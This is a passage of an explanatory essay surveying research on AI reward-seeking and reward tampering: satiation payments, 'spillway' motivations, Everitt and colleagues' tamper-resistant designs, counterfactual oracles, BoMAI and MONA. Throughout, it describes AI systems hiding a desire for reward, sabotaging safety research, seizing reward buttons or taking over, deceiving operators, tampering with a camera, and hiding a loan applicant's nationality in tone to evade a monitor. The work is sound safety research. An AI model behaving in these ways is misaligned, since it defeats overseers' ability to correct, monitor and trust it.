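In the first of two samples, Claude said it didn't think it had cheaply-satisfied preferences of the kind described, but chose the donation. Mallen later noticed that the second option also had a $50 spending limit, which mistakenly made the guaranteed donation always at least as good. With that limit raised to $60 in the second sample, Claude declined to choose either option, saying that naming a charity would only be a guess at what a helpful AI would say. Mallen donated the $55 from the first sample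 and $10 from an earlier experiment.

The trial reveals little about what Claude wants. An AI with no hidden desire for reward might answer this way, but so might one that thought it should hide such a desire. According to a summary of its reasoning in the second sample, Claude denied being a reward-seeker "that secretly wants a number to go up", and this made Mallen suspect that Claude saw such a desire as unwelcome. Mallen also offered only one size of donation, and so couldn't have found the point of indifference even if Claude had answered eagerly.

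### How satiation could fail

Mallen thinks the biggest obstacle at present is finding out what an AI wants. An AI might hide a desire for reward because it doesn't trust the offer, or because it expects developers to trust it less if it admits this. Developers can make honesty more attractive by keeping their promises, even in experiments.

A satisfied AI might also work less hard, because reward may be what keeps it going after its code has failed the tests for the tenth time. Some people who commented on drafts of the essay saw no reason the AI would become less useful, while others were nearly certain that the loss of usefulness would make the plan fail.

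In theory, a pure reward-maximiser would work just as hard for even a tiny extra reward. Mallen therefore argues that if satiation makes an AI much less useful, its desire for reward probably doesn't control its behaviour well enough to drive a competent takeover. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI could give up easily on dull tasks and still seize an easy opportunity. Developers could train a satiated AI to try harder, but this might make it care less about the guaranteed reward and so weaken the deterrent.

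The AI may also have ambitions that no small reward can satisfy. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a person's desire for oxygen with the desire to make the world better. A person with enough air stops wanting more, but the desire to improve the world has no such limit, so someone with both desires is never fully satisfied. Even an AI that only wanted one car to be red could use extra energy to make more certain that the car was red and to build defences against anyone who might repaint it.

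A weak AI with one insatiable desire may still cooperate, because a failed takeover would cost it the satisfaction of its other desires. Suppose satiable desires make up nine-tenths of what an AI cares about, and the rest is an ambition that only a takeover would fulfil. With U = 0.99 and t = 0.9, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 0.89, or 0.80, so the AI should refuse a takeover with less than an 80% chance of success. If the proportions are reversed, it should refuse only when the chance is below 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the size of the ambition matters.

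The reward doesn't deter sabotage that developers can't detect. An ambitious AI could do poor safety research on purpose and still receive it. Satiation might even encourage this, because the AI no longer needs to do good work to satisfy its desire for reward. Mallen compares this to feeding people who fundamentally oppose a government, which gives them more time and energy to organise a rebellion.

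Developers therefore need to know whether a desire for reward hides another goal, and they can't find out with current tests. Højmark and colleagues' results with o3 are consistent with the model wanting to please its grader either as an end in itself or to serve another goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up to that work, proposes testing this by changing what a model believes about its grader's power over its long-term goals. If the model tries to please only graders that can affect those goals, it is probably using reward as a means. The follow-up also suggests that reward-seeking will be hard to train away, because developers can't reward a model for not trying to get reward. If so, accommodating the desire may be more practical than removing it.

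The AI may also doubt the promise even if the developer has always kept it. Developers control so much of what an AI knows that it could reasonably suspect them of planting its memory of past rewards. It might also expect them to stop rewarding it once they no longer need its trust. If it expects them to break their final promise, it has less reason to trust the one before, and the same reasoning can lead it to doubt the current one. Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, argues that lying about reward is likely to damage trust even after training, because AIs that do a lot of research will probably keep learning from their interactions.

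The AI may also misjudge its own chances. If its chance of success is 20% but it believes the chance is 95%, it will go ahead despite a limit of 0.89. The calibration might not reveal this error, because there the AI only weighs a lottery whose odds the developer has stated. Mallen notes that current AIs often confidently attempt tasks too ambitious for them to complete reliably.

Finally, no promise can deter an AI that is almost certain to succeed. Ut is below 1 unless the payment is perfect and the AI trusts it completely, and p may approach 1 as the AI becomes more capable. Mallen accepts that satiation will eventually stop working for this reason and calls it "currently quite speculative".

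Mallen recommends satiation mainly for AIs that are too weak to take over and mostly want to help, but whose desire for a high score makes their safety work sloppy. If satiation removes that desire, their other motives might produce better work. The developer could even drop the bonus, so that the AI has no reason to think about how anyone will grade it. One drawback of satiation is that developers would see less of the natural misbehaviour that could warn them a model is unsafe.

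### Creating a desire that is easy to satisfy

Satiation can't stop an AI from cheating out of habit. If it has learned to automatically exit a program before the tests can fail, giving it reward in advance won't change that. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving the AI a safer reason to cheat. The name comes from a dam's spillway, which releases floodwater through a safe channel. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would give the model a desire to score well on its current task. When flawed tests reward cheating, training should then strengthen this desire instead of a more dangerous one.

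After training, the developer tells the model that it will get the maximum score for anything it does that isn't dangerous. Wanting to score well then gives the model no reason to prefer one harmless action over another, so its other motives should guide it. A model that can't get a program to work would keep trying honestly or tell the user that it had failed.

The essay compares the model to a student who takes pride in meeting the teacher's standard even if the teacher records the wrong grade. Such a student has no reason to break into the school's records, and the model similarly has no reason to tamper with a number stored in a computer, because that number isn't the score it cares about. Ideally, the model would also believe what developers tell it about scoring, care only about its current task and keep the same motives throughout deployment.

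Anders Cairns Woodruff, the proposal's main author, adds that a model that mainly wants reward has a reason to avoid anything that would endanger that reward, such as an attempted takeover. This is true while an attempt is likely to fail. An AI that expected to succeed might see a takeover as the safest way to secure its score, unless it trusted the developer's promise just as much.

The desire to score well may also crowd out better motives. If this desire alone is enough to earn full reward, training the model to be helpful may only teach it to act helpfully for the score. The desire could also make the model cheat earlier in training, or leave it less capable once the desire is satisfied. A model that cheats to achieve a goal may be better at planning for new situations than one that cheats out of habit, and so more dangerous if it turns against its developers.

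*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) describes the first tests, which used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained the model on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4, which has the intended desire to score well. They then gave the model a "warm start" by training it on answers to 200 programming problems in which an unsatisfied PRISM-4 decides to cheat. Next, they used reinforcement learning on 93 problems, each with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The model could earn the reward by writing the expected answers directly into its code. Finally, they told the model that its desire was satisfied and measured how often it cheated on 10 new problems.

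For comparison, they trained other versions with inoculation prompts that asked for or allowed cheating.

| Method | Cheating in the final test |
|---|---|
| Spillway with warm start | About 10% |
| Spillway without warm start | About 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that specified the method of cheating | About 0% |

The comparison is unfair to inoculation prompting, because the versions that used it had no special training before reinforcement learning. The prompt that specified the cheating method did best, but it works only if developers know in advance how a model will cheat. The warm start had a similar advantage, because its examples used the same kind of cheating that the later training rewarded.

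It is also doubtful that the model acquired the intended desire. On simple tasks with correct tests, it still cheated when unsatisfied, although an honest program would have earned the same score. In the one published warm-start answer, the model reasons that it would write a correct program if it were already satisfied. Training on answers like this may have taught the model directly how to behave in the final test.

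One commenter points out that the model may have learned to cheat only when it saw its training prompt. They suggest repeating the experiment with two unrelated prompts, one for training and one for the test. Until somebody does this, the 10% figure is weak evidence that satisfying a desire reduces cheating. The experiment also couldn't show whether a satisfied model works less hard, because every training task was faulty and training didn't make the model more useful.

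### Can the button buy enough time?

These incentives might need to last only until somebody finds a better method. Byrnes asks whether an AI that wants button presses could help find one, if its designers promised to press the button in return for a solution to AI alignment. Until then, security measures would have to keep the AI from seizing the button.

Byrnes says this is "not a completely crazy idea" but doubts it would work, because he expects the AI would find it easier to subvert the setup, perhaps by persuading somebody to connect it to the internet. An AI able to solve the alignment problem and explain the solution to a person could probably do that already. Looking inside the AI might confirm that it was trying to escape, but the designer should already expect that, and confirming it wouldn't give the designer a safe plan.

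Rewarding only successful plans makes the problem worse. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 20% chance of finding a plan that earns a button press, and a 90% chance that the designer will keep the promise. Honest work then has an 18% chance of earning a press, so the AI should try to seize the button if its chance of success is higher than that. Satiation would raise the threshold to 89% by also rewarding honest attempts that fail.

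But Mallen expects a satiated AI to do good safety research because it has other motives, such as wanting to help. Byrnes's agent may have none if the designer has removed its other drives, as Byrnes suggests. If its desire for presses were satisfied, its only reason to solve the problem would then be a small bonus, which it could earn with any plan that convinced the designer.

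## Can an agent be designed so that tampering gains it nothing?

Incentives don't change the agent's desire for reward. A more ambitious plan is to build an agent that gains nothing from tampering with its reward, by changing either what it maximises or how feedback reaches it.

### Rocks and diamonds

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare several such designs in a small grid. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and the designer wants diamonds, but not rocks, in a goal area. At each step the agent observes the reward

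Rₜ = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The two parameters make up the agent's reward function. Each is +1 or −1 and has its own square in the grid, which flips the sign when the agent steps on it. The signs start the wrong way round, so rocks earn +1 and diamonds −1. Another square represents the designer, who corrects both parameters if the agent steps on that square.

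A standard agent maximises the reward it will observe. It avoids the designer, flips the diamond parameter so that both parameters are +1, and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem, in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was for the agent to judge imagined futures by the reward function it has when it makes the choice. Let Θₜ be the reward function in force at step t, Sₜ the state at that step, and m the last step. At step k, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

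R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

Schmidhuber's agent instead maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

Rewriting the reward function can directly raise the first sum but not the second. The agent may still care indirectly about its future reward function, because that function will determine its later actions. How it behaves depends on whether it takes this into account.

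If it does, it protects its current reward function. In the grid, it gathers rocks and stays away from the designer and the parameter squares. It hasn't inflated its reward, but it has avoided correction, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering.

If it doesn't, it plans as though today's function will guide all its later choices, which may be false. It then has no reason to avoid the designer, seek correction or flip the parameters. The designer's square is next to its starting point, so the agent walks across, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. This good result depends partly on the layout. If the designer were in a far corner, the agent would presumably gather rocks.

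The results rest on three assumptions:

1. The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read it, since the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
2. The reward function carries no information about how the world will change. This fails if, for example, the designer's reaction to a change would tell the agent something useful.
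3. The reward for a state depends only on that state, and not on which reward function is in force when the agent reaches it.

Under all three assumptions, an agent that plans around later changes to its reward function has no motive to influence the function except to preserve it. Under only the first and third, an agent that ignores later changes has no motive to influence the function. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between these agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the designer change it. A designer who expects to make mistakes should prefer the agent that ignores later changes.

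Both agents need a reward function that they can apply to possible futures. A program that scores pictures of an office would work, but a designer with a button wouldn't, because the agent can't look up whether the designer would press it. The agent would have to learn a rule from past presses, which fit both "reward comes when the office is tidy" and "reward comes when the button goes down". If it learned the second rule, it would still take the button, even though it judges the future by its current reward function.

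### A working version

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea into a practical training method, MCVL. MCVL treats each new experience as a possible change to what the agent values. When a reward differs enough from the agent's prediction, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. The agent then uses its current reward estimates to score how each copy would behave. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

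In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch makes rocks appear to be worth +10 instead of −1. An ordinary learner exploits the switch. MCVL rejects the misleading experiences because a copy of the agent that learns from them starts pushing rocks, which gets a low score under the current estimates. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

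The method needs some initial data that contains no hacking. The researchers collected this data for the grids in versions without the flaw. Random movement was enough for the robots because it rarely triggered the flaw. The checks also add a lot of computation, and in most experiments the checks used the environment's true dynamics to predict what each copy would do. In the tomato-watering puzzle, where a bucket makes every plant look watered, the researchers supplied a model of the world that was free of the illusion, which removed much of what makes the puzzle hard.

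Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimates are always within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can lower true performance by at most 2ε compared with rejecting it, but nothing guarantees that ε is small. MCVL also protects whatever values the agent starts with. In the original grid, where the starting function rewards rocks, the agent would presumably reject the designer's correction.

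### Learning the intended reward

In direct learning, an agent instead treats the intended reward function, Θ*, as a fact it doesn't yet know. The agent maximises the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θ*) and uses what the designer says and does as evidence about Θ*. This learning is uninfluenceable because no action the agent takes can change Θ*.

In the grid, a direct learner that trusts the designer's corrections goes to the designer as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. Unlike the agent that ignores later changes, it has a reason to cross the grid to be corrected. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source of corrections, the direct learner would disregard that source.

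The weak point is that the agent never observes Θ*, so it can't learn from experience how the designer's behaviour relates to Θ*. Somebody has to specify that relation in advance, for example by assuming that people act more or less rationally to get what they want. This assumption doesn't hold for corrections from a designer whom the agent has drugged or threatened. If the specified relation is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. The agent's incentive to gather information can also be dangerous, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

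Another approach uses the reward function that would have been in force if the agent had followed some harmless policy. In the grid, that might be going to the designer and staying there. An agent that has learned how the designer makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a function rewarding diamonds. It therefore gathers diamonds, whatever has happened to its actual reward function.

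*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) illustrates this approach with a robot at a concert venue. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later it earns reward for serving drinks to anyone wearing one. A person checks the age of only 1% of guests, so the robot gives everyone a wristband to serve more drinks. The solution bases the later reward on whether a guest would have a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID. Handing out extra wristbands then gains the robot nothing, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

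This method avoids having to specify how people's behaviour reveals what they want. But the agent has to predict how people would have acted in a history that never happened, and it may ignore real corrections as a result. If a designer notices a fault only because of something the agent did, the agent disregards the correction, because the designer would never have noticed the fault under the harmless policy. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* therefore warns against this approach where people want actual control over the agent.

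Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs. An agent could learn the intended reward while ignoring the possibility that someone will change how it learns. The designer could then switch off the learning if it went wrong, and the agent would have no reason to prevent it.

### False inputs

An agent can leave its reward function untouched and still feed it false information. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. One square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. A standard agent fills its view with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area. Judging the future by the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because the agent hasn't changed the function.

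In principle, the reward function could depend on every action the agent has taken as well as on what the agent sees. In this grid, it could give reward only if the agent goes one step up, then moves right, and then stops, which is the way to deliver the real diamond. But a designer who knows the correct moves could program them directly and wouldn't need reward.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy, defining what the agent values in terms of its learned model of the world instead of its observations. Hibbard gives the example of caring about dogs that are out of sight, probably resting in the kitchen. Someone who wants the dogs to be happy has a reason to avoid any delusion that would hide how they are doing.

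The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations. This program has internal states z, which can represent things the agent doesn't see. The utility of the history is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

where the sum runs over all the possible internal histories z. If the only thing that matters is whether an office is tidy, worth 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, the sum is just the probability that the office is tidy. An agent that is 90% sure gets 0.9. Hanging a photograph in front of the camera doesn't raise this figure, because the history includes the act of hanging it. A good model would predict a tidy picture whatever the state of the office, so the picture is no longer evidence.

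However, the designer has to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The definition must describe "office" and "tidy", perhaps with text and pictures, well enough to match something in the model the agent later learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep looking. Hibbard supports the approach with two simple examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

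Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence that the office is tidy as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the retrained one for the opposite of what the designer wants. The agent might also game the reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

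The beliefs have to represent the task, too. Training a model to predict observations doesn't teach it to track tidiness if tidiness never affects what the agent will see. The second grid avoids this problem. Adding a fifth fake object clears the agent's view, so the real positions of the diamonds matter for predicting later observations.

### Feedback from elsewhere

These designs assume that some trustworthy information reaches the agent. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues study how much it needs, using a corrupt-reward decision process. This is the standard model with a true reward function and a corruption function C added:

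observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

C_s does the same job as the earlier function d, except that the corruption depends on the agent's state. For the robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, C turns every reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged in the kitchen. The measure of failure is regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than an agent that knew everything about the world would.

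Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no agent can do well if any pattern of corruption is possible. They therefore assume that some states, such as being back in the laboratory, are known to be safe, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Even then, an agent that tries to maximise *true* reward, and treats observed reward only as evidence, can do almost as badly as possible. In a 25-state world chosen to be difficult, its average regret can reach 0.96 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

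The agent fails because all its evidence about a state comes from being in that state. Suppose a robot visits two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and knows that at most one of them corrupts its readings. It reads 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The true values could be 0 and 1, but they could also both be 0 (if the second room is corrupt) or both be 1 (if the first is). Now suppose that in each room the robot gets readings for both rooms, and both times it reads 0 for the first and 1 for the second. These must be the true values, because otherwise both rooms would be corrupt.

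Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. The robot could, for instance, ask a person in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower. The researchers prove that the agent's average regret falls to zero if it can always get from one state to another and can learn each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the reports can be wrong, so the majority is right.

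Feedback could come from people who carefully evaluate situations while the agent is in the laboratory, or from stories, which can describe almost any situation. Watching what a person does is less reliable because it mostly gives information about states within easy reach. None of these sources corrects for people who are consistently mistaken about what is good.

A designer could apply the same idea to the reward button by rating recordings of the agent's earlier work from a secure room. But the proof assumes that most states are free of corruption, which is false after a lasting seizure. Once an agent has soldered the wire, every later state is corrupt unless the ratings reach the agent by a different route.

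### Settling for a good option

If better feedback isn't available, the agent can optimise less hard. A *quantiliser* first explores, then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is above some threshold, and stays there. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. Under the 2017 paper's assumptions, average regret is at most about 0.06 per step if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt.

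Everitt and colleagues tested this in a grid with several goal squares worth 0.9 and one corrupt square that appeared to be worth 1 but was really worth 0. The table gives averages over 100 runs. Q-learning, a standard method, mostly picks the action with the highest estimated value, while softmax picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimates.

| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
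|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser (threshold 0.8) | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The quantiliser did far better than the others, but its true reward varied a lot between runs because a quantiliser that picks the corrupt square stays there. It also needs good options to be common. A very capable agent might find a thousand ways to seize the button and only a few ways to finish a hard task, so choosing among them at random would usually mean seizing the button.

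### An oracle whose answer nobody reads

A designer can also try to separate the agent's reward from its influence on the world. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) considers an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A clever oracle might word its answers to manipulate people into releasing it. The paper's *counterfactual oracle* gets reward only when nobody reads its answer.

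After the oracle answers, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. The rest of the time, the designer shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read what it wrote. If the question is the value of some quantity F and the oracle answers o, its reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that gives the best expected score for an honest estimate. The oracle gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because it earns reward only when nobody sees the answer.

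The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. In their simulation, publishing a forecast changed the result. For example, a company that would have made 6 with its forecast hidden made 7.8 when the oracle published a forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero. Its published forecasts remained wrong, since the real profit was 30% higher than it would have been if the forecast had stayed hidden.

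The design works only for questions that an automated system can score. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must run the trial whenever the answer is hidden. People also can't respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The oracle learns slowly too, because it gets feedback only when its answer is hidden, which might be for one question in a hundred.

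The automated scorer is still part of the reward channel. If an answer could exploit a bug in the scorer, the oracle would have a reason to write that answer. The design removes the incentive to manipulate readers, but the designer still has to secure the scorer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can choose only from a short list of answers the designer considers safe. People read these answers, so the oracle may bring about what it predicts. It must also optimize only for its next answer, since a series of individually safe answers might add up to a dangerous message.

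### An episode that ends at the door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes the sealed-room design mentioned earlier. The agent, BoMAI, exchanges text with the operator, who types in its rewards. If the operator opens the door, the agent gets 0 for every remaining step of the episode.

Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent might still have a reason to seek power in the outside world, even though the episode ends before it can affect that world. The rewards are stored in a computer, and the agent might suspect that what counts is the number in memory. It might then trick the operator into starting a process that later changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, past experience can't show that this suspicion is wrong. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diagram with the right arrows doesn't ensure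 that an agent will behave well, because the agent acts on its own beliefs about the world.

Cohen and colleagues bias those beliefs against theories that use more memory. A theory in which outside events affect the current episode's reward has to simulate the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than simulating only the room. BoMAI therefore multiplies each theory's prior probability by βˡ, where l is the memory the theory uses during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using the dangerous theories for good approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

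The proof assumes that the dangerous theories need more memory. Cohen and colleagues found that successful game-playing agents used more memory in larger environments, which indirectly supports this assumption. The guarantee applies only in the long run, so the agent might still act on a dangerous theory early on. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over.

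BoMAI can still deceive the operator, because it gets reward for a convincing answer whether or not the answer is correct. The rule about the door also gives it a reason to keep the operator inside. If the operator asks whether some symptoms need urgent treatment, answering "yes" could end the agent's supply of reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may deceive the operator, but argue that this isn't an existential danger, so people could discover the faults and improve the setup.

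### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, brought short horizons to language models. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for everything that follows from it, including later rewards. MONA trains each action only on its own immediate reward:

choose a to maximise r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

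Here r_I is the ordinary reward for the step and r_A is an overseer's approval, based on how useful they expect the action to be later. Approval replaces the agent's own long-range planning, so training favours plans that make sense to the overseer. Suppose an agent unscrews a wall panel today to short the reward wire tomorrow. Ordinary training could reinforce unscrewing the panel because of the reward it leads to. Under MONA, that later reward doesn't count towards the first action, which is reinforced only if the overseer approves of it.

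The Google DeepMind researchers tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash in two tasks, each with two steps. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less observed reward but did better on proper tests that the researchers had held back.

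The second task was to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then make a decision using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. It scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, and the monitor almost never penalised it. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without that information, and swapping the nationalities didn't affect its decisions.

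The third test, Camera Dropbox, is closer to tampering. An agent in a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results that the original team released for neural networks and adds a version in which trained classifiers provide the approval.

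| Training | Tampered with the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that rarely manages to do anything will rarely tamper. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the poor result to too little training. It is still unknown whether learned approval would remain safe in an agent that had mastered the task.

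Under MONA, the overseer has to judge a plan before seeing whether it works. In one variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the job. The hidden signals returned, because the model being trained learned to sway the frozen copy with its tone. If approval depended fully on real results, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. A designer who presses the button only after inspecting the finished office therefore can't serve as the overseer.

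MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that looked up the expected answers. A modern agent can do a great deal in one step if that step is running a long program, so the designer must keep each step too short for the agent to do anything dangerous in it. Even then, the agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

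### What the designs cost

MONA gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues think it would have had difficulty learning move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent can also look ahead a few steps instead of one. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but also made tampering more likely. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

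The other designs have different drawbacks. MCVL needs clean data and extra computation, the quantiliser is designed to pass up the best option, the two oracles can answer only some kinds of question, and BoMAI requires a person to be shut in a room.

Of the designs described here, only MONA comes with experiments on language models, and those used short tasks and a model that is now several generations old. MCVL would be hard to apply directly to language models because it requires a learner that stores its experiences and estimates the value of each action. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's behaviour without such estimates. The other designs have been tried only in small simulations or exist only as mathematics.

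### Will a trained network have the designed objective?

Everitt and colleagues say in their 2021 paper that they deal only with *outer alignment*, which concerns the objective a designer gives the training process. What the trained network ends up pursuing is a separate question, known as *inner alignment*. Their results show what an agent would have reason to do if it maximised the stated objective, but not that training would produce such an agent.

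The gap matters most for designs that rely on the agent's reasoning. A designer can write Schmidhuber's objective into the training program, but a language model doesn't use that program when it acts. If Turner is right that reward reinforces behaviour and doesn't automatically become the agent's goal, the model may learn some other aim that led to the same behaviour in training. Whatever objective the designer wrote, the model might protect its reward function, accept correction or ignore the reward function altogether.

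MONA depends less on the network's goals, because it changes which behaviour training reinforces. The first step of a two-step hack gets no extra reinforcement, whether the model's goal is reward, the task or something else. But short-sighted training may still produce a model that plans ahead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn by predicting one small piece of text at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

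They also concede that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would create. A model could still carry out a long hack because of a "character" its developers gave it by other means. If it had learned to want the reward button before MONA training, the training would discourage that desire only where it lowered the immediate reward or the overseer's approval.
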